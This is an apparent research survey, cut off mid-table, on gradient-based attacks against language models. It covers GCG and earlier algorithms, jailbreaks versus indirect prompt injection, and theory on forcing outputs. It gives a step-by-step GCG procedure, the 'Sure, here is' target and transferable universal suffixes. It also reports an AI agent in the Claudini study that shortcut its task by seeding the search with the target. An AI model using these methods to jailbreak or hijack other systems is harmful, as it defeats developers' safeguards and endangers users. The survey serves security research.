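# Practical constraints on gradient-based adversarial attacks against language models

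## How gradient-based attacks on language models work

A gradient-based adversarial attack on a language model is an automated search for input text that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. The search uses the model's gradients, which are numbers computed from its internal weights that estimate how a small change in the input would change the output. The result is usually a short string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a human reader. Adding this adversarial string to a request that the model would normally refuse can make the model comply. The best-known algorithm for finding such strings, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023.

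*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) points out that people build such attacks with different aims. Some want to know what a real adversary could do to a working system, while others want to know how badly a model can behave in the worst case, even if nobody would carry out the attack in practice. An attack can answer the worst-case question and still be useless to a criminal, who has limited space, faces filters, and often has no copy of the model.

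### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them: about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3, according to Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one (in the simplest setting, the most probable), appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. If the input is $x_{1:n}$ and the reply has $H$ tokens, then

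$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Language models first learn to predict internet text, and they need further training to refuse requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence. Developers train the model on a very large body of raw text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use the later stages partly to curb harmful output, and this training produces the refusal messages that users see.

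After a harmful request, a model trained to refuse assigns a much higher probability to tokens that begin an apology than to tokens that begin an answer. An attacker searches for extra input that reverses this ranking. The model can still have the knowledge needed to answer after this training, which is why NIST describes attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities.

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template that puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) before it and a marker that opens the assistant's turn after it. The user can't edit either one. Carlini and colleagues stress that this makes the attack much harder, because the attacker no longer controls the tokens immediately before the reply and has to influence it through earlier ones.

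### Why gradient descent does not work directly on text

The attack is easy with images because pixel values are practically continuous. An attacker can compute how the loss (a number that is small when the attack is succeeding) depends on every pixel, nudge all the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Carlini and colleagues did this to several open models that accept pictures alongside text. In every trial, they made the model produce the toxic phrase they had picked within 500 steps.

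Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and gradients with respect to that vector exist. But a step of gradient descent moves the vector to a point that belongs to no token, and an attacker can only submit tokens. Rounding to the nearest real token tends to lose what the optimisation gained, and Cakar and colleagues call this loss the projection gap.

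Exhaustive search is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token replacement in one such string would take about 2.56 million runs of the model. Practical algorithms fall between these two approaches, and most use gradients to guess which replacements are worth testing.

### From HotFlip to the failures of early 2023

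The guess goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by topic and read them character by character. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ then means removing the one at $a$ and putting a one at $b$, and the gradient of the loss $J$ gives an estimate of the effect:

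$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing gradients) yield this estimate for every possible swap, whereas testing the swaps individually would take a forward pass for each. HotFlip also kept several partly altered texts as candidates while it searched. This let it fool the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when the classifier had to assign the wrong label with 90% confidence. However, the formula extrapolates in a straight line from the current character, so the estimate gets worse the further a swap moves from that character.

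In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the method to words with a different goal. They looked for one string that would work on any input, by minimising the average loss over a whole dataset. When a model had to recognise that one sentence follows from another, a single added word cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Longer strings worked better in a test on film reviews, where one added word brought accuracy on positive reviews down to 46% and ten words brought it down to 13%. They also found a string that made the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, write racist text whatever the user had typed, and the same string worked on a larger version.

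GCG builds directly on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to find prompts that reveal what a model has learnt about facts and sentiment, not to attack it. Its search picks one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist the $k$ most promising tokens for that position, and then runs the model on each of the $k$ versions to see which scores best. Because the gradient is used only to make the shortlist, its errors do little harm.

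Other groups tried to make the problem continuous. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, in which the attacker optimises a table of probabilities with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. The model receives a blend of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. The attacker adjusts the table by ordinary gradient descent, then draws real tokens from it. GBDA cut one news classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 2.5%. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposed PEZ, which maintains a continuous prompt. According to *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), PEZ rounds that prompt to the nearest real tokens at each step, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the unrounded prompt.

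Making a generator write a particular phrase is much harder than flipping a classifier's label, since there are only a few labels. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) attempted it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* with ARCA, an algorithm that updates one token at a time and searches over the prompt and the output together. ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens to get a better estimate than HotFlip's. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities.

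ARCA and GBDA did badly against chat models. Carlini and colleagues gave each attack 30 tokens to place after the question and asked for only one to three tokens of toxic output. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 but 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned to avoid harmful text. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

These results could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the same team tested the attacks on GPT-2, using cases where brute force had already found a string that produced the required output. A competent attack should solve all of them, but ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached only 30.6%. The failed attacks were therefore poor evidence that chat models were safe. The team conjectured that a better optimiser would break these models, and GCG appeared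 the same year.

### One step of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, first choose a target opening for the reply, one that affirms the user's request and repeats it, starting with words like "Sure, here is". They then add a 20-token suffix to the request, which they leave unchanged, and optimise the suffix so that the model's reply begins with the target. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer.

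A longer target would have tied the attack to one of many acceptable wordings. With a shorter target such as "Sure", the attack could reach its target without getting the model to fulfill the request, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce that word.

Write the target as $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$. The quantity to minimise is the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability of the target given the input:

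$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}).$$

A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. At a loss of about 0.69, the probability of the full target is one half. Every token in the target must then have a probability of at least one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the target. Jones and colleagues observed that attacks often succeed at much lower probabilities.

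Each step of GCG then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the current input and compute the gradient $\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}$ for every suffix position $i$, where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the token now in that position. This gives one number per vocabulary token, an estimate of how the loss would respond if that token stood there instead.
2. For each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative values. Twenty positions give a shortlist of 5,120 single-token replacements.
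3. Draw a batch of 512 candidates at random from the shortlist. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one token changed.
4. Run the model on all 512, compute the true loss of each, and carry the best one into the next step.

"Greedy" refers to taking the best immediate candidate, and "coordinate" to changing one position at a time. As written, the algorithm does not compare the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so a step can increase the loss.

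GCG makes a seemingly small change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests its whole batch of candidate substitutions there, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions. Zou and colleagues ran both with the same batch size and number of steps, alongside GBDA and PEZ, on two open chat models with seven billion parameters each. One test required the model to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, with the attacker writing the entire user message. The other required only a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request.

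| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2-Chat | Harmful request, Vicuna | Harmful request, Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

AutoPrompt was already good enough to get Vicuna to comply. GCG improves on it mainly when the attacker needs an exact output, such as a particular command, which is harder to get than a cooperative tone.

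GCG can also produce universal suffixes, each meant to work across many requests. It sums the losses over a set of requests and adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama-2-Chat succeeded on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 held-out requests. Zou and colleagues also summed losses over several models, and the resulting suffixes worked, at very uneven rates, on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

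Running 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 model evaluations for one 20-token string. Counting the gradient computation as one more evaluation per step brings the total to 256,500, or 513,000 for two models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives 513,000 as GCG's budget and puts it five to six orders of magnitude above the budget for attacking an image model. A universal string takes even more evaluations, because every candidate has to run on each request currently included in the optimization.

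The attacks take less time than one might expect from those numbers. Cakar and colleagues needed 81 minutes to optimise a suffix with standard GCG on a small open model, and about two and a half minutes with their own continuous variant. Neither time is an obstacle for an attacker who wants one string for one small model, but the time adds up for one who needs a new string for each target or works on a much larger model.

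### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the security of language models, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking". The two attacks can use the same algorithm, but they differ in who supplies the text and who is harmed.

In a jailbreak, the user types the adversarial text to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. The user gets what they asked for, which breaks the developer's rules and harms whoever the content is later used against. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for the user, and the model acts on them.

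Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and listed where the injected text can come from: web pages that a search tool retrieves, emails that an assistant processes, code in public repositories, and snippets that a user copies and pastes into a chatbot. They found that text on a web page that people couldn't see could still redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

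Greshake and colleagues wrote their injections in ordinary language and did not need gradients. They noted that such attacks take little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model. An optimised string is therefore worth computing only if it works better than an injection written by hand.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection also place different constraints on an attacker. A jailbreaker controls the whole message, can try again after a refusal, and doesn't need the text to look innocent to anyone else. Someone planting an injection doesn't know what the user will ask or what text will surround the string, and the model may read it only once. Making the model begin with an affirmative reply is also often useless for an injection. If the model is part of an agent (software that feeds the model's output into tools and returns the results to it), the attacker needs the model to produce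 a command the tool will accept.

### Access, transfer and success rates

GCG requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Most commercial models allow only black-box access, so attackers usually rely on transfer, optimising a string on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Wallace and colleagues pointed out early on that universal strings that transfer would worry defenders, because one skilled person can compute a string and share it with people who need neither the model's weights nor any expertise to use it.

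Jain and colleagues doubt that white-box jailbreaks matter much in practice, since anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals and does not need an adversarial suffix. This argument is convincing for jailbreaks but does not apply to prompt injection. If a company runs its email assistant on an open-weight model, an outsider can download the same weights and compute gradients on them, but cannot retrain the company's copy.

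The standard measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal under a stated test. The rate depends heavily on the test. Wallace and colleagues, attacking question-answering models, counted only exact matches with the chosen answer. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for a toxic word, so they counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

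Cakar and colleagues ran GCG for only 200 steps and scored the replies produced with the resulting suffix. The success rate was 76% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 0% when they scored the same replies with HarmBench, an evaluation tool that checks whether the content is actually harmful. The phrase test gave 39% even without a suffix, so a good part of the 76% was not due to the attack.

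Even a sound success rate from the laboratory leaves out most of what stands in a real attacker's way. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that compute and access were the limits worth modelling, because no human checks what goes into a chatbot and the permitted input is so long that length hardly matters. That describes a user at their own keyboard. Carlini and colleagues expected tighter limits for a third party, and across both settings the constraints are these:

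- The string has to fit into whatever space the attacker controls.
- Its characters have to pass through input filters and turn back into the intended tokens on the other side.
- The output has to come in a form that does something, such as a valid command.
- The text may have to look natural enough to get past a human reader or an automatic check for gibberish.
- Without the weights there are no gradients, and the attacker depends on transfer from another model.
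- Each new string can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

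## What theory says an input can force

Several of these constraints limit how long the attack string can be and which characters it can contain. How much these limits hinder an attacker depends on how much control over the model a given amount of input provides. Theoretical answers differ partly because "forcing" a model can mean making a kind of behaviour likely or making the model write one exact text, which is much harder.

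### Bringing out a rare behaviour

The best-known theorem is about kinds of behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that brings out any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved source $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved source $\mathbb{P}_+$:

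$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read anything. A prompt $s$ shifts the weights as evidence would, and the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)} .$$

The attacker therefore wants text that the ill-behaved source would plausibly write and the well-behaved one would not. Safety training can make $\alpha$ tiny, but each such sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved source.

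The theorem needs two assumptions. The sources must remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$ adds, on average, more than some fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds. The ill-behaved source must also stay bad whatever comes before it. If every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, the source's average score has to be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then some prompt pulls the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

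$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The prior probability enters the formula only through its logarithm. For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at 5 to 20 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which means a prior between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add at most three sentences.

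Common protections make the required adversarial prompt longer but don't rule it out. A protective system prompt lengthens it by a number of sentences roughly proportional to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the user also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. If the developer samples $n$ answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the formula gains only a $\log n$ term inside the brackets.

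The prompt in the proof is sampled from $\mathbb{P}_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model, so an attacker can't do much with the proof. In their experiment, Wolf and colleagues replaced $\mathbb{P}_-$ with a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. About three sentences from the copy made the original model disagreeable too, which is close to the predicted length. This is encouraging for the theory, but the behaviour was a personality trait, and the copy came from the model being attacked.

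The assumption that the bad source stays bad after every prompt is the hardest to accept, since nobody could check it. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so a model that writes one offensive sentence and then apologises satisfies the theorem.

In the experiments, the estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the same model before that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The second effect would shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

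*Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes, instead of using the mixture, that the attacker can move the model's output distribution by at most a fixed distance. The chance of finding a jailbreak then rises with that distance and with the ratio of harmful to safe answers available. The assumption keeps the theory simple, but a theory should ideally predict the distance rather than assume it.

### Counting inputs and outputs

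Exact outputs allow a simpler argument with hardly any assumptions. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same input always produces the same output. An attacker who wants to be able to force any of $N$ outputs therefore needs at least $N$ different inputs. There are $V^k$ strings of $k$ tokens from a set of $V$, so

$$V^k\ge N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{\log N}{\log V}.$$

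Random sampling barely changes this, since one input can give only one output a probability above one half.

There are $10^{15}$ possible 15-digit numbers. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists how many tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary belong to various restricted sets. From these counts, we can calculate the minimum input length needed to force an arbitrary 15-digit number using only tokens from a given set.

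| Tokens the attacker may use | Size of set | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII (basic Latin letters, digits, punctuation) | 25,420 | 4 |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 5 |
| Chinese | 700 | 6 |
| Single characters | 94 | 8 |
| "Zalgo" (stacked accent marks) | 48 | 9 |

Three ASCII tokens give only about $1.6\times10^{13}$ strings, which is too few, while four give about $4\times10^{17}$. Cutting the set from 25,420 tokens to 48 raises the minimum length only from four tokens to nine, because that length depends on the logarithm of the set's size. By this count, a filter that bans most characters does little to hinder the attacker.

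Geiping and colleagues used 256 ASCII tokens to make Llama-2-Chat produce a chosen 15-digit number. That is 64 times the four-token minimum obtained by counting strings, and there are about $10^{1128}$ such strings of 256 tokens. Four tokens may not be enough in practice, because a chat model answers most gibberish with a few kinds of reply, so many numbers may have no four-token string that produces them. But 256 tokens allow so many strings that capacity is not a plausible limit, and the attacker is limited instead by the search for a string that works.

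Two other findings support this. On GPT-2, the older attacks missed most of the solutions that Carlini and colleagues knew existed. Geiping and colleagues report that their optimisers performed poorly with the smallest token sets, even though there are about $10^{430}$ possible strings of 256 tokens drawn from the set of 48.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a formal version of the counting bound. If the prompt's length is limited to some fixed fraction of the output's length, slightly below one, every model has long outputs that no such prompt can force. They also show that when the output grows faster than the prompt, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero. These results offer limited reassurance about jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker only has to force a short opening and the model writes the rest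 itself.

The bound also applies only to an attacker who wants to be able to force any output. Some texts can be forced with much shorter prompts. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses this to test for memorisation, treating a text as in some sense stored if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. However, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that prompts which the released code marks as successful often fail when the model actually generates the text. The code gives the model the correct earlier tokens and checks each prediction, but small numerical differences can make the model produce different tokens when it generates the text itself.

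### Prompting as a control problem

Engineers ask which states a machine can reach under a limited control signal. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply this question to language models by asking which outputs a prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce, given some fixed text.

Their theorem concerns self-attention, the part of the model that passes information between tokens. At each position, a self-attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The fixed text on its own would produce some output, and part of that output may point away from the one the attacker wants. The attacker's tokens have to cancel this part. Each of them can contribute only a limited amount, so the desired output is unreachable if, at any position $i$ of the fixed text,

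$$\lVert \mathbf{Y}^{\max,i}_{x,\perp}\rVert>k\,\gamma_i .$$

The left side is the size of the part the attacker needs to cancel. On the right, $\gamma_i$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in Wolf and colleagues' theorem) depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest vector an attacker's token can have. The limit on what the attacker can cancel grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

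The proof covers a single layer, while real models stack dozens with other operations in between. The condition can only rule outputs out, and it may not rule out many, because $\gamma_i$ contains an exponential of the sizes of the weights and vectors and can be very large.

The experiments instead look for prompts that work on whole models. Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each, to make a chosen token the most likely next one. They used a simple greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for longer ones. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they could force the token that actually came next in the text in at least 97% of cases, and targets among the 75 tokens that were already most likely in at least 85%.

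Success on Falcon-7b fell to 46% when targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Some of the least likely tokens could be forced with four prompt tokens or fewer, and among the targets the search reached, lower-ranked ones did not need longer prompts. A low probability is therefore poor protection against an output being forced.

The other 54% of targets may be unreachable, or GCG may have missed the prompts that reach them. Counting prompts doesn't settle which, because Falcon's 65,536-token vocabulary allows far more ten-token prompts than there are targets. These results also cover only one output token at a time. *When control meets large language models* (2026) still describes the same gap, with lower bounds from prompts already found and upper bounds for self-attention only.

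*GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which outputs users can reach over the course of a dialogue and finds that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This does not contradict the attack results, because controllability requires the desired outputs to be reachable from every starting point, and *GenCtrl* does not address how to choose the best input for a given target.

### Attacks that bypass the tokens

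An attacker who could write directly to the model's internal vectors would have far more room than one who can only choose tokens. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more. He let the attacker add any numbers at all to the vectors of the first $a$ tokens, just after the embedding layer, and used gradient descent to make the model continue with a random sequence of tokens. The longest sequence he could force in half of the trials followed a simple law:

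$$t_{\max}=\kappa a,\qquad \kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}.$$

The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one token's vector controls. Each vector has $d$ entries of $p$ bits, and an output token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits to specify. Fort measures $\kappa$ and, from $\kappa$ and these bit counts, calculates $\chi$, the number of input bits the attacker needs per bit of output.

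One vector controlled 24 output tokens in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and about 128 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version. On the small model, putting up to about 100 random tokens between the attacked vector and the output made no visible difference. Beyond that the attack gradually weakened, and at 2,000 tokens one vector controlled only about eight output tokens, down from 24.

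$\chi$ is less steady than Fort suggests. It was 15 to 25 across the Pythia models, but it was 49 bits per bit for Microsoft's Phi-1. The largest Pythia model also had a lower multiplier than the 1.4-billion-parameter one, despite having longer vectors.

Fort also attacked the 70-million-parameter model through its tokens, trying every vocabulary entry at one position at a time. Forcing one output token took about 12 input tokens and forcing four took about 33, or roughly eight input tokens per output token overall. The token attack was more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits per output bit, while the vector attack needed 22. It is weaker because a token has only about 16 bits, while a vector in this model has 8,192. Fort concludes that tokenisation itself is a strong defence.

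If the rate of 8 bits of input per bit of output held for Llama-2-Chat, a 15-digit number would take about 28 ASCII tokens, well above the counting minimum of four and well below 256. The rate may not hold, because Fort used small models without safety training, random text and a search that visited each position only once. A better optimiser might therefore need fewer tokens.

Later work sharpens the contrast between vectors and tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a model can reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text from a single trained vector, and that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which adds tokens one by one until perfect reconstruction fails, finds that the frozen model limits how much fits. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that suitable input vectors can make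 a modern transformer produce any output, but the proof doesn't apply to models that accept only tokens. These results matter mainly for systems that accept images or insert retrieved documents as vectors, since an attacker typing into a chat window can't use them.

### How hard the search has to be

If search is the main limit on attacks, the useful theory would be about how much an attacker must search. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length forces a given output is NP-complete, even for one request and one answer under deterministic decoding. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but a fast method for always deciding whether one exists would also quickly solve a huge number of other problems that have no known fast solution.

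The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer for which a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This shows that some transformers are hard to attack, but not that any model in use is one of them. GCG's record on open chat models suggests that many real cases are much easier.

For attackers who can only send queries, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a different lower bound. The minimum number of queries they need is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks about what they are trying to learn. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker who optimises a string on their own copy of a model and sends it once.

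Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak string. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) models this using the physics of disordered magnets, treating the injected text as a magnetic field. In its data, the chance that every attempt fails can fall exponentially with the number of attempts when the target model is weak, but only polynomially when it is stronger. The magnet model is an analogy that reproduces these two patterns, so it offers little guidance about untested language models.

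*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that a developer can prepare a model for adversarial suffixes of length $M$ by training it on suffixes whose length grows only as $\sqrt{M}$. If attack suffixes became a hundred times longer, the training suffixes would need to be only ten times longer. The proof covers a simplified linear transformer, but tests on real models showed the predicted correlation.

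A universal string has to work on requests that the attacker did not optimise it on. Yu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of requests needed for optimisation grows in proportion to the string's length. For a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, by their formula, an attacker needs about 176,000 requests to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new requests is within ten percentage points of the rate on the requests used for optimisation. Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests, and their suffix's success rate was four percentage points lower on new ones.

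## Experiments on length, allowed characters and tokenisation

Counting the possible strings shows that an attacker needs at least four tokens to force a model to output an arbitrary 15-digit number, but Geiping and colleagues used 256. Because the gap is so wide, only experiments can show how much limits on length and characters hinder an attacker in practice. Their experiments cover an unusually wide range of targets and character sets, but are now dated because nearly all of them attack the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023.

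Geiping and colleagues had access to the model's weights and ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps, with 512 candidates per step. They kept a strict system prompt that Meta had recently withdrawn because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. To score a string, they sampled 50 replies, measured how much of the target text each one contained, and averaged the results. A success rate of 60% can mean that 30 replies contained the whole target and the rest none of it, or that every reply contained 60% of it. The rates may overstate the attack's success for targets such as web addresses, which are useless to an attacker if only partly correct.

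### Length of the string and of the target

In the number test, the model had practically no chance of producing the chosen 15 digits without an attack. Given the 256-token string, it produced them in every reply. The 70-billion-parameter version also failed this test, so size alone did not protect against the attack.

Geiping and colleagues then varied the length of both the string and the number. Longer numbers needed longer strings, and the string may have to grow faster than the number. If so, the model's input limit also limits how much text an attacker can force it to produce. The evidence for faster growth is weak because GCG's random choices made results at neighbouring lengths vary a lot, and a better optimiser could change the curve.

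They also forced the model to write the abstract of their own paper, which is more than a hundred words long, with 62% success, using a string longer than the abstract. Strings of only 8 or 16 tokens made the model swear at the user every time, though one such string worked only 43% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied target length more systematically. They fixed the adversarial string at 20 tokens, made it the whole user message, and ran GCG for 1,000 steps on each of 800 target sentences. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply included the exact target. For targets of up to ten tokens, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama-2-Chat 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna and less than 10% on Llama-2-Chat. Lengthening the adversarial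 string from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama-2-Chat from 40% to 67% for opening sentences from Wikipedia and from 29% to 47% for news headlines.

The attack's success also depended on the kind of text. On the same model, it forced 55% of toxic sentences but only 20% of opening sentences from corporate emails. Safety training had evidently not made the toxic sentences any harder to force. Cherepanova and Zou attributed the difference to predictability, since the attack more often forced the kinds of text that the model could predict better. This pattern was not clear when they compared individual sentences, but it held in the extreme case of random tokens. The attacker has to supply whatever the model can't predict, which in a random sequence is everything, and the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time.

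Random sequences are therefore a hard test for newer optimisers. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones, and tested each new version under a fixed computing budget. The task was to find a 15-token string that would make a model output ten random tokens. On targets the agents had not seen, the strongest published method reached a token-forcing loss of 4.02 on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Automatic tuning of its settings lowered the loss to 2.45, and the best algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26.

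The paper's formula sums the loss over all ten tokens, but the reported figures look like per-token averages. Versions that failed completely scored about 12, which matches the loss on a single token for a uniform guess among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens. If the figures are per-token averages, the typical target token had a probability of about 2% with the published method, 9% after tuning and 77% with the new algorithm. At 77%, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will often produce the whole target.

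A 15-token string that produces ten random tokens is within a factor of 1.5 of the minimum length, since the counting bound requires at least ten input tokens when input and output share a vocabulary. Fort needed about eight input tokens per output token on a much smaller model.

However, a string longer than its target could contain the target. GPT-5.5, another of the agents, noticed this within eight attempts and started its search from a copy of the target, which brought the loss down to 0.04. The researchers excluded that version because they wanted better optimisers, but a real attacker could use it and might not need an optimiser at all. Cherepanova and Zou compared their strings with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. On Llama-2-Chat the optimised strings made the target more likely than the request did, but on Vicuna the request usually did better. When the input has room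 for the target, an optimised string is worth computing only if the model does not comply with the plain request or if a filter would detect the target.

Very short targets are easier to force with a string of limited length. *Claudini* reports that 20-token strings found by the same Claude-written algorithm made a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection output the single word "Hacked" in all 50 test cases.

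Jailbreaks, which only need the model to begin its reply with a short opening, are less sensitive to prompt length than attacks that force an exact output. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) lists typical lengths: 20 tokens for GCG, about 60 for AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts), and about 480 for an attack that combines a long hand-written template with random search. Its own method adds fewer than ten tokens, often an ordinary phrase about the style or format of the answer. These are lengths of successful prompts, so they don't show how often such short additions fail.

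Other attacks do need longer strings. *LARGO* (2025), an attack that produces fairly natural text, succeeded on Llama 2 13% of the time with 50 tokens, 42% with 200 and 65% with 300. In Zou and colleagues' test, GCG did nearly as well on Llama-2-Chat with 20 tokens of gibberish. The two tests differ in other ways, but a string that has to read well probably needs more tokens to be as effective.

A longer string can also do worse. *MARAGE* (2025) optimised a universal string to make a model copy out documents that a search tool had placed in its input. When tested on a different collection of documents, the rate of exact copying rose from 28% with five tokens to 88% with 20, then fell to 78% with 40. The longer string seems to have been fitted too closely to the documents used in the optimisation. Some tokens may be unnecessary even in 20-token strings. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removed tokens that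 contributed little, shortening suffixes by up to about 10% on average without a clear loss of success. In one case it cut a suffix from 30 tokens to 18.

### Which characters the attacker may use

An attacker may have to avoid certain characters because a form rejects them or because they would look suspicious. Geiping and colleagues simulated this by restricting GCG to subsets of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. The table shows their results for each subset on the seven-billion-parameter model. "End reply" means forcing the model to produce the special token that ends its output, and a dash means they gave no figure.

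| Tokens allowed | Size of set | End reply | 15-digit number | Reveal system prompt | Promise refund |
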